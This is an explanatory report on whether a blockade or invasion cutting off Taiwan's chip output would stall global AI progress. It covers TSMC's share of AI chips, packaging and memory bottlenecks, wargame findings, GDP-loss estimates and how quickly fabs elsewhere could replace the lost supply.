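# Would losing Taiwan's chip output stall global AI progress for years?

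## What Taiwan makes for AI and what a cutoff would remove

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims as its own. Its factories make most of the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does nearly all of that work. Bloomberg Economics judged in a report on the Taiwan Strait that war is probably not imminent but that the risk is rising as China's military grows stronger and its government less patient about unification. A blockade or an invasion would keep Taiwan's chips from the rest of the world. In this report, a cutoff means any event with that effect, whether or not the factories survive.

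Estimates of the damage are often given in dollars of lost economic output. AI developers would care more about lost computing power, or compute, and AI forecasters care about how much later AI would reach a given level of ability. No fixed rate converts one of these measures into another. A year without new chips need not delay AI by a year, and one can infer very little about AI from a trillion dollars of lost car and phone production. The calculation has to start with lost compute, which depends on exactly what Taiwan does in making an AI chip.

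### From design to server

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs), while Google and Amazon developed the TPU and Trainium, respectively, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei designs chips in China. Most of these companies send their designs to TSMC to be manufactured, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, produced most of the public numbers on this supply chain.

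A chip factory, or fab, prints the chip's design in layers onto a silicon wafer twelve inches across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Today's leading AI chips use processes labelled 3, 4 and 5 nanometres, which are among the industry's most advanced (the 4 is a variant of the 5). One wafer yields dozens of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, though one in Arizona now makes AI dies too.

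To work as an AI chip, a bare die has to exchange data with memory faster than ordinary wiring allows, so the manufacturer mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon wiring layer called an interposer. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version of it is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). One of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs joins two very large dies to eight memory stacks this way. Other companies then fit the finished chips onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks.

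### Why Taiwan's share is 62% in one place and 92% in another

Bloomberg Economics estimated that, as of 2024, Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that compute rather than store data. It drew on data from Bloomberg Intelligence and on work by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The global total presumably includes every fab able to make such chips, including Samsung's in South Korea and Intel's in the United States, whoever their customers are.

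The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024) puts the figure at 92% for logic chips of 10 nanometres and smaller. It gives no year for the data, so it is hard to tell how much of the thirty-point gap comes from new fabs elsewhere and how much from the difference in definitions.

Other commonly cited figures are for TSMC, not Taiwan. Epoch AI notes that analysts often put the company's share of advanced capacity at about 90%, which may include older 7-nanometre lines. For 5 nanometres and below, Epoch uses a range of 85% to 95%. That share includes wafers from Arizona. Bloomberg's 70% is TSMC's share of revenue from contract chipmaking across old and new processes, and has little to do with AI.

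None of these figures is a share of AI chips. Epoch AI finds that nearly the entire world supply of AI chips flows through TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, with roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2025 output at the equivalent of 530,000 H100s. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip used here as a unit, so a chip with twice its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from around the start of 2026, puts all the AI compute delivered so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of those must have been new that year, and Huawei supplied around 5% of the new computing power. Until US export controls tightened, Huawei imported dies from TSMC and memory from abroad,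 so even that share overstates its independence.

Roughly 95% of new AI compute depends on TSMC. The figures above 90% are therefore closer to the truth for AI than Bloomberg's 62%, though partly by coincidence, since they measure something else. Bloomberg's figure suits its purpose of modeling phones, cars and everything else with a chip in it. Applying it to AI would imply that more than a third of the supply would survive a cutoff, when only about a twentieth would.

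If Taiwan's 62% vanished, AI developers might still be able to redirect wafers from other products. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Other uses included phones, PCs and networking equipment. The remaining 38% would be more than three times what AI was using, and even on the 90% figure the remainder would roughly match it. In principle, Nvidia and Google could outbid phone makers for those wafers, but they would first have to redesign their chips for another company's process. AI's demand is also growing, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometres, where Epoch AI expects capacity to become a more serious bottleneck. Even if the designers overcame these problems, they would have no obvious place to package the dies.

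### Packaging is the tighter chokepoint

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on estimates from industry analysts. They put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. These estimates imply a roughly sevenfold rise in three years. As of July 2026, all of this capacity was in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026).

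AI chip designers also couldn't gain much packaging capacity by outbidding other buyers, because they already use most of it. Epoch AI estimated that the four designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, compared with about 12% of advanced logic dies. Its later components explorer shows their share of packaging falling to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. A packaging shortage was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025.

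Wafers made in Arizona still have to be packaged in Taiwan before they become usable AI chips. TSMC's plant near Phoenix produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025 and has since moved to volume production. Tom's Hardware found that TSMC's American plants send all their chips about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, after which the finished GPUs go on to server assembly. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the newer GB300 is also packaged in Taiwan from dies made in America. In a cutoff, the Arizona fab could keep making dies, but they would pile up unpackaged.

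In July 2026, the United States did no advanced packaging for TSMC's AI chips. Intel does advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, mostly for its own products, but it has started to attract outside customers. Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a campus in Peoria, Arizona, and plans to start production there in early 2028. It signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC has promised to do CoWoS packaging at its own plant in Arizona before 2029. Until one of these plants opens or Intel packages many more chips for other companies, making wafers in the United States does little to protect the supply of AI chips.

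### Memory and servers

Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made outside Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs in South Korea, while Micron, the third supplier, makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. A cutoff would therefore remove part of Micron's output, but the two Korean firms could keep supplying HBM, at least if the fighting stayed away from Korean ports. No plant in the United States makes or packages HBM yet. SK Hynix aims to start at a site in Indiana in the second half of 2028.

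At the moment memory is the scarcest ingredient. Epoch AI found all three suppliers effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025. A cutoff would reverse this quickly, since memory stacks are useless to an AI developer without a die to sit beside and a line to mount them on. Korean HBM would go from shortage to surplus. (The substrates under the interposer are a smaller worry of the same type as Micron's memory: they come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.)

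Server assembly looks like the easiest step to move out of Taiwan. Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the world's AI servers, but a Tom's Hardware piece on Taiwan's exports noted that they are expanding in the United States and Mexico. Trade figures show that production is already spread across several countries. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* counted $159 billion of American data-centre equipment imports from Taiwan in 2025, $142 billion from Mexico and $86 billion from Vietnam. The coalition is an advocacy group that campaigns on tariffs, but its argument does not depend on Mexico being close behind Taiwan. Wistron has since opened a factory in Texas that makes the core boards for Nvidia's current systems, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*. A cutoff would leave these plants intact, but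 they would run out of GPUs to install.

### What keeps running, and what stops

A cutoff would remove the supply of new chips from Taiwan. This matters so much only because the world's stock of AI compute has been growing extraordinarily fast. Data centres outside Taiwan would not be switched off, and the chips already installed there would continue to train and run models. AI chips generally last for several years, though the exact number is disputed.

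Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 the rate was closer to sixfold a year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Rubin ships in volume.

If sales have risen 2.5-fold a year for some time and few chips have been retired, about 60% of all AI compute is less than a year old and about 84% is less than two years old. The installed stock equals only about thirteen months of sales at the current pace. If sales stopped completely, the world's compute would stay at its current level. With continued growth, it would have been 2.5 times as large after one year and a little over 6 times as large after two. These ratios, which measure the compute shortfall, are close to the maximum because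 Huawei would keep producing chips, other fabs would take over some of the production, and a lack of memory or electricity might have slowed growth anyway.

Without new chips, the world would lose growth in both raw compute and the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that raw compute grew 2.6-fold over the year and agent capacity 4.6-fold, so the shortfall in agent capacity could be worse than raw compute figures suggest.

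As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, stockpiles would not fill the gap for long. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at cost rather than sale price. This included $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of work in progress and $3.8 billion of raw materials, probably mostly HBM. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the total to data-centre GPUs. If the same share applied to finished goods and all those GPUs were B200s, one of the main Blackwell models, Nvidia would have had a little over a million finished chips, at a production cost of about $6,000 each. The actual mix included other chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 older H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China.

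Even a million chips is a limited reserve, since Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia normally sells its finished goods and nearly finished work within about a quarter. The work in progress might not be available at all, because Epoch AI's central assumption is that 70% of it has already entered packaging, which for Nvidia's AI chips is done in Taiwan. Google and Amazon hold no finished-chip inventory of their own, since their manufacturing partners carry it.

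Epoch AI counts a chip as sold once it is delivered and ready to install, but data centres can take a while longer to bring it online. The computing power in use would therefore keep rising for some time after the last shipment left Taiwan, probably by the equivalent of weeks or months of normal growth.

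## Whether the factories would survive a blockade or a war, and the economic cost

The amount of computing power the world would lose in a cutoff depends on how long the cutoff lasts and whether TSMC's fabs can resume production afterwards. China could cause a cutoff in three broad ways. It could declare a quarantine, using its coast guard to stop ships bound for Taiwan while claiming to enforce customs law. It could impose a full blockade and let nothing through by sea or air. Or it could invade. A quarantine or blockade might leave the fabs undamaged but still halt production, mainly because Taiwan would run out of fuel.

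*LightsOut?* (Cancian, 2025) describes the most detailed public attempt to simulate a blockade of Taiwan. A team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21 games, the team set in advance how much force each side could use, from boarding ships without opening fire up to American strikes on the Chinese mainland, and played through 20 weeks. In the other five, outside experts could escalate as they liked over three to five weeks. The team used a model to estimate Taiwan's electricity and industrial output from the cargo that arrived each week. The games had no winner because nobody knows how much hardship would make Taiwan or China give up.

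### A quarantine might spare the chips

Finished chips are light enough to leave Taiwan by air, and the materials needed to make them are not bulky. In the CSIS model, chip production can therefore continue even when few ships arrive, as long as the fabs have priority for power and water, planes are still flying, and someone is willing to fly in hazardous chemicals and gases. Civilian aircraft would need waivers to carry some of these, so military aircraft might have to carry them instead. If a quarantine stopped only ships, AI developers might hardly notice it in the first few weeks.

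In the mildest war game, China only boarded and seized ships, and Taiwan kept its forces close to its own coast. Only 13% of merchant ships got through, and by week 9 electricity production had dropped below half its normal level. Taiwan did much better when it used its navy and air force against the boarding parties. It destroyed most of the Chinese vessels within a few weeks, electricity never fell below 61%, and conditions were back to normal by week 14. The fabs could probably have run throughout, since in the model they keep their power until electricity gets much scarcer than that. But after losing those vessels, China would have had to choose between backing down and sending its navy.

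China could also aim a quarantine at chips. Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese forces to make planes approaching the island declare their cargo, or possibly land in China first for inspection. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said China could justify a quarantine by alleging violations of its laws on making or exporting chips. China might exempt its own purchases and cut off only other countries. The CSIS team assumed that trade across the strait would continue as normal in the boarding scenarios, partly because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips.

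### How a blockade stops an undamaged fab

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. In mid-2025 it had stored enough natural gas for 12 days, coal for 45 and oil for 146. The oil is less useful than it looks because Taiwan normally uses only 1% of it to generate electricity, though private generators could burn more in an emergency.

Cancian's team modelled how long these stocks would sustain Taiwan in an absolute blockade, in which nothing arrives. Gas runs out by week 3, and electricity production falls to 73% of normal. The government starts rationing and most manufacturing drops by half, but the fabs keep running. Coal runs out by week 9. Electricity production then falls to 24% of normal, and chip production stops along with virtually all other manufacturing.

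Preparation helps somewhat. With two more weeks of fuel in storage and strict rationing from the start, chip production falls by half in week 12, and most of the economy shuts down in week 18. Under Taiwan's plans for greener energy, which use more gas and no nuclear power, the shutdown comes in week 7. The nine-week figure is probably a little optimistic because it assumes that Taiwan's last nuclear plant is running. Taiwan closed that plant, which made up about 6% of its generating capacity, in May 2025, as the team was finishing its work.

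A war in the Middle East partly tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026. After fighting broke out in late February between Iran and the United States and Israel, most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, but Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) concluded that even a long closure would probably not interrupt AI chip production. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption, but this cost only about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, but chipmakers could probably outbid other users for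 that too.

This finding doesn't apply to a blockade. During the Hormuz crisis, gas was for sale elsewhere and tankers could still reach Taiwan, so a rich enough buyer could get what it needed. In a blockade, TSMC could outbid a steelworks for the remaining power, but it couldn't buy its way to gas on a tanker that China had seized or sunk. Epoch AI allowed for this when it wrote that only a "truly catastrophic" energy crunch would stop the fabs.

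Taiwan could in principle keep the fabs running even in a severe power shortage. If electricity production fell to 24% of normal, TSMC would need about a third of what remained to run at full capacity. The CSIS team assumed that the government would put homes and emergency services first. In its model, chip and electronics makers lose 44% of their electricity when total production falls to 40% of normal, and 92% when it falls to 20%. A government that saw TSMC as America's strongest reason to help might decide differently. Even with enough power, the fabs would still need chemicals and spare parts from abroad.

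The bigger uncertainty is whether the United States would break the blockade. In the war games, when China used submarines and mines and Taiwan fought back alone, electricity fell to about a third of demand by week 10. When American forces joined in against the same threat, Taiwan had full power from week 7 and never ran out of coal or oil. In a harsher game, where China also attacked convoys with missiles and aircraft, electricity dropped to 35% at its worst but recovered by the end of the 20 weeks. That recovery came with the loss of more than a hundred merchant ships and hundreds of aircraft on each side. Taiwan's electricity fared worst in games where China bombed the grid itself or could use much more force than its opponents. The model tracks electricity and imports, so it doesn't estimate how many chips would be lost.

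Bloomberg Economics assumes that a full blockade would stop chip exports at once and that the world's chip inventories would run out within weeks. It models a year-long blockade, mostly to compare scenarios, but expects a real one to be broken or lifted much sooner. If the fabs had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. After a short blockade, the loss might be smaller than it first appeared, because chips made while the fabs still had power would be in warehouses, ready to ship.

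Fabs can also stop without a blockade. *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, reports on a game about how China might gain control over Taiwan's chip industry without going to war. CNAS ran the game once, in April 2021, with 30 participants playing the United States, China and Taiwan over four turns of a year each. At the start, corrupted code halts three TSMC fabs for two months and causes a global shortage of leading-edge chips. CNAS set the two months as part of the scenario, so they are not evidence of how long a real stoppage would last. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a similar exercise with American officials and companies that use chips. It found generally no good short-term options for responding to the disruption if China tried to take Taiwan.

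### In an invasion, the fabs are on the battlefield

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports on 24 war games of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. CSIS's summary gives no figure for chips. But Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China’s battle for Taiwan would be* describes massive damage to Taiwan's transport and basic services, so it seems unlikely that many chips would leave the island.

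CNAS (2022) ran its own invasion game, *Dangerous Straits*, set in 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* that neither side won control of the air, so flying chips out would presumably have been impossible. Becca Wasser, one of the game's leaders, said in CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022) that no one felt they had won or lost by the end, which suggests that a real war could be long. Neither result shows how many fabs would survive.

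Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully, because many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' utilities, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible. Fabs that had only lost power and staff might then restart within months, as after a blockade, but rebuilding fabs would take years.

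### Would Taiwan destroy its own fabs?

In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They wanted to deter China without relying on the United States either to fight over Taiwan or to abandon it. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, the plan also included targeting chip plants in China and threatening a long insurgency. Their main argument, which Electronics360 quotes, is that China's high-tech industries would stop in the middle of a huge war effort and that the economic costs would last for years after it ended.

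One objection to destroying the fabs is that it would hurt Taiwan's defence. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and that a chip embargo on China would work better. The missile objection only matters if the war lasts long enough for new chips to end up in new weapons. The embargo is a stronger alternative, since Taiwan could lift it. China might also doubt that anyone would blow up the fabs after a successful invasion, since doing so would mostly punish the people of Taiwan.

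Another objection is that the threat is unnecessary because China couldn't run the fabs anyway. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued this in a CNN interview in the summer of 2022. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, as reported by NBC Bay Area. He said an invasion would leave the fabs "not operable" because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. He also warned that China would suddenly lose its most advanced components (Taipei Times, 2022). McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, likewise argued that an invasion would cut China off from vital inputs that the United States and its allies control.

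Liu had an obvious interest in making TSMC seem not worth seizing, but TSMC does depend on foreign suppliers, especially ASML for its lithography machines. CNAS (2022) was more worried, saying that control of Taiwan's fabs and their skilled workers would give China roughly half of the world's chipmaking capacity and almost all of the most advanced capacity. CNAS may be right about what China would own, but China would still need foreign suppliers to make much use of it.

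Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported, based on unnamed sources, that both companies have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials it could do so remotely. If so, the companies could already carry out much of the "broken nest" threat to make Taiwan's chip factories unusable without explosives, and ASML might be able to restart the machines for a friendly owner.

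In all of these cases, AI developers outside China stop receiving Taiwan's chips during the war. Fabs left idle might be exporting again within months of its end, but if Taiwan carried out the threat to demolish them, they would be gone for years.

### What the trillions measure

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. It put the loss from a year-long blockade at 5.3%, which comes to a little under $6 trillion. The damage reaches the economy in three ways: factories run short of chips, trade collapses under sanctions and blocked shipping, and financial markets panic. The main assumptions and results are:

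| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries, such as cars | −30% | −65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | stops entirely |
| Jump in the VIX, an index of expected stock market swings | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| US GDP in the first year | −3.2% | −6.6% |
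| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |

The output figures rest on the strong assumption that production falls in proportion to chip supply, so a carmaker that gets 30% fewer chips builds 30% fewer cars. This could be too pessimistic, because companies have stockpiles and would save scarce chips for their most valuable products. It could also be too optimistic, because a car can't be sold if it lacks even one irreplaceable chip. If all production in chip-using industries stopped, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world GDP.

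The chip shortage would directly cause less than half of the 9.6% loss. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's value added (the match with the blockade figure is a coincidence). Even if all of them cut output by 75%, the direct loss would be about 4% of world GDP. The rest must come from knock-on effects in other industries, lost trade and falling markets.

Bloomberg Economics' 2024 version put the cost of a war at 10.2%, rising to 14% if all production that uses chips stopped. It used older trade data and assumed a deeper cut in advanced electronics, 85%, because a war would also severely restrict access to South Korean chips. The similar totals only weakly support each other, because both versions use much the same method.

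Independent estimates vary more. According to Cancian's survey of the literature, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the cost of a blockade without lethal force at $2 trillion a year, or about 2% of world GDP, and called this a minimum. The highest estimate draws on a 2016 RAND study, also cited in the survey, of a severe, year-long war between the United States and China. RAND gave no global total, but the losses it estimated for the two countries were about 50% higher than in Bloomberg's 2024 war scenario, which could imply a global loss of up to 15% of GDP. Most such models are built around changes in demand, so they handle sudden gaps in supply poorly.

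These estimates all measure GDP, which is a poor guide to what would happen to AI. A quarantine that held up container ships but let cargo planes through could cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars while barely reducing the supply of computing power. A short war that destroyed the fabs could reduce that supply far more than it reduced GDP. Battery-electric cars rely heavily on older chips of 28 nanometres or larger, which Bloomberg's analysts consider much easier to replace than those at 5 nanometres and below, so car production could be well on its way to recovery while AI developers were still waiting for new fabs.

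## How fast factories elsewhere could replace the lost chips

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs or put them out of reach for years, AI developers would depend on fabs in other countries. Their wait would depend on whether those fabs already make the right chip, could be adapted to make it, or still have to be built. Fabs that had lost only power and staff would be an easier case, because nobody would need to replace them.

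### The steps, from quickest to slowest

The quickest way to replace lost AI chips is to use wafers that a suitable fab now devotes to other products. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and it could start making more as soon as other customers gave up their place. The extra dies would take at least three to four months, roughly the time a wafer spends in a leading-edge fab. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the same fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year, and Nvidia could outbid Apple for that capacity. But little capacity is idle, and the market research firm TrendForce, in *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*, describes a worsening shortage of advanced processes. Nearly every extra wafer for AI would therefore have to be taken from phones, PCs or other products.

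Using Samsung's or Intel's fabs takes longer, because a chip's physical layout depends on the manufacturing process. Engineers have to redo the layout with the new maker's building blocks, check it, order new masks and run test wafers. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a business analysis from early 2026, says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate for a company in a hurry. Nvidia has some experience of working with two makers. In 2020, Samsung made its gaming GPUs while TSMC made its data-centre GPU of the same generation. A rich company can pay several teams to work in parallel and order production wafers before testing is finished, but it can't skip the months each trial wafer spends in the fab.

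The new fab then has to raise its yield, the share of dies that work. This is unusually hard for AI chips because their dies are so large. In the simplest model, the chance that a die has no defects is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 cm² works 90% of the time and an AI die of 8 cm² works 45% of the time. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, those figures fall to 74% and 9%. Real yields are higher than the model predicts because designers can rescue many faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. Even so, a process that is good enough for phones may be nearly useless for AI. Running more wafers helps engineers find the causes of defects sooner, but each round of changes takes months to test.

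Building a new fab is slower still. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in January 2026 that it takes two to three years. As Stratechery quotes him, the $52–56 billion TSMC then planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with the real effect coming in 2028 and 2029. TSMC's Arizona project has taken longer. The company chose the site in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but expects to start volume production only in 2027, because it must first install the equipment and get the line working consistently, and customers must approve their own designs on it. Extra construction crews can shorten the building work much more than these later steps.

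A fab also needs machines, materials and people. The equipment suppliers TSMC lists for its first Arizona fab are American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so most of them could still deliver during a war in Taiwan. The hardest machines to get are ASML's extreme ultraviolet systems. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 and has sold roughly 300 in all, about half of them to TSMC. Replacing TSMC's machines would therefore take more than three years of ASML's output at the 2024 rate. This is less serious for AI because AI uses only a small part of the world's leading-edge wafers, and a cutoff would free the machines now on order for new fabs in Taiwan. A higher bid can move a buyer up ASML's queue, but it does little to increase how many machines ASML ships that year.

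Most of the special chemicals come from Japan, but Taiwanese companies also supply fabs outside Taiwan. One of them, Gudeng, is the leading maker of the sealed pods that protect masks inside extreme ultraviolet machines. A shortage of minor parts like these could stop a fab in Texas or South Korea for a while, but the parts should be far easier to replace than a fab.

The worst shortage may be of engineers. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab because too few local workers could install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. In a war, many of those technicians would be stuck on the island. High salaries could draw engineers from other chipmakers or bring back TSMC veterans living abroad, but they couldn't give new engineers ten years of experience.

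### What exists outside Taiwan

In December 2026 the main sites able to make leading-edge logic chips, or preparing to, are these:

| Site | Process | Status | Planned wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 | 20,000 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 | About 30,000 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and its successor A16 | Under construction; production due by the end of the decade | Not published |
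| TSMC Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | 2 nm and A16 in fab 4; more advanced processes in fab 5 | Early construction | Not published |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, a rival to TSMC's newest processes | In volume production since late 2025, mostly for Intel's own processors | Not published |
| Samsung, South Korea | 5 nm to 2 nm | In production | Not published |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Start-up planned for 2026–27 | Not published |
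| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Pilot line since 2025; volume production planned for 2027 | Not published |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 3 nm | Production due in 2028 | Not published |

The two output figures, 20,000 wafers a month for the first fab and more than 600,000 a year for the first two together, come from TSMC's early plans. TSMC's current description of the site gives only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. The dates for Arizona's second fab and for Japan come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, which 张's *台积电法说会* transcribes in Chinese.

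The first Arizona fab is the best evidence that TSMC's methods can work abroad. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. But TSMC relied on engineers from Taiwan and a process it had already perfected at home. Samsung has made 3-nanometre chips since 2022 and began mass production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, but it has struggled with yield, and Rapidus has never made chips in volume.

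TSMC broke ground on the fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony Wei announced a further $100 billion of investment, and President Trump said this took the total to $365 billion. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports the company's correction that the $100 billion was the sum it had already announced in July and the total was still $265 billion. A White House official still repeated the higher number, but TSMC's figure is presumably right because the budget is its own.

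Neither total is much use for predicting when chips will arrive. The money covers 12 fabs and packaging plants plus a research centre, and most of them have no public opening date. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for fabs three to six, which looks optimistic for the fifth. If the fifth took as long as the second, which TSMC was already building in late 2022, it would open in the second half of 2031. But if TSMC built it in Wei's two to three years, it would open by the end of 2029.

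### How much they could cover after one, three and five years

Turning this list into a share of lost AI chips requires knowing how many wafers AI uses. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI companies received about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, that makes about 25 million in 2026. A B200 GPU counts as roughly 2.3 H100s and needs two dies, so if every chip were a B200, the year's supply would take about 22 million dies. At 45 good dies per wafer, that is about 490,000 wafers, or 40,000 a month. The real number could easily be 50% higher, since many AI chips provide less computing power per wafer than the B200.

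Suppose Taiwan's fabs stop supplying chips for good at the start of 2027, South Korea and Japan stay out of the war, and AI companies can outbid most other buyers. Without the cutoff, AI's use of wafers might have grown by 40% a year, about as fast as analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to grow in 2026. Computing power grows faster than wafer use because each new generation of chips does more per wafer.

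| Time after the cutoff | Wafers a month AI would have used | Wafers a month AI could get elsewhere | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 55,000 | 4,000–8,000 | 7–15% |
| Three years | 110,000 | 25,000–60,000 | 23–55% |
| Five years | 215,000 | 80,000–160,000 | 37–74% |

Packaging capacity determines the one-year figure. Arizona's first fab alone could make dies from 20,000 wafers a month, but almost nobody outside Taiwan could package them into finished chips. Intel reportedly has an order to package more than 3 million of Google's TPUs in 2028, which works out to about 11,000 wafers a month if each TPU has two large dies. The estimate assumes that Intel and smaller packaging companies reach between a third and three-quarters of that rate by the end of 2027.

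By the third year, new packaging plants in Arizona should have opened. In the low estimate, AI gets half the planned output of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, while in the high estimate it gets all of that output plus 10,000 wafers a month from Samsung, Intel and Japan. In the high estimate after five years, six Arizona fabs make 25,000 wafers a month each, other makers add 10,000, and nearly all of these wafers go to AI. The low estimate is half that, to allow for delays and competition from other buyers.

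The supply of new chips would thus regain its 2026 level some time between the second and fifth year, but would still be well below what it would have been without the loss of Taiwan's output. The gap would be wider in computing power, because in the first year AI companies would mostly get Blackwell chips, made on a 4-nanometre process, instead of Rubin chips, made on a 3-nanometre process. The least certain assumption is that TSMC's Arizona staff could run and expand the site without help from Taiwan. If they could not, even the low estimates of supply would be too high.

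### Why published estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

A LessWrong post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, cites two very different forecasts. One, from a report, is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from a 2022 podcast discussion, is that the world's chip production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The post describes the 20 months as the time rivals need to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't give the assumptions behind the figure. It is a plausible estimate of the technology gap, since Samsung and Intel already have processes close to TSMC's newest, and 20 months is about enough time to redesign a chip for one of them. But replacing the lost volume would take much longer. Wei allows more than 20 months for building a single fab, and a company with a process as good as TSMC's would still need many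 more fabs to match its output.

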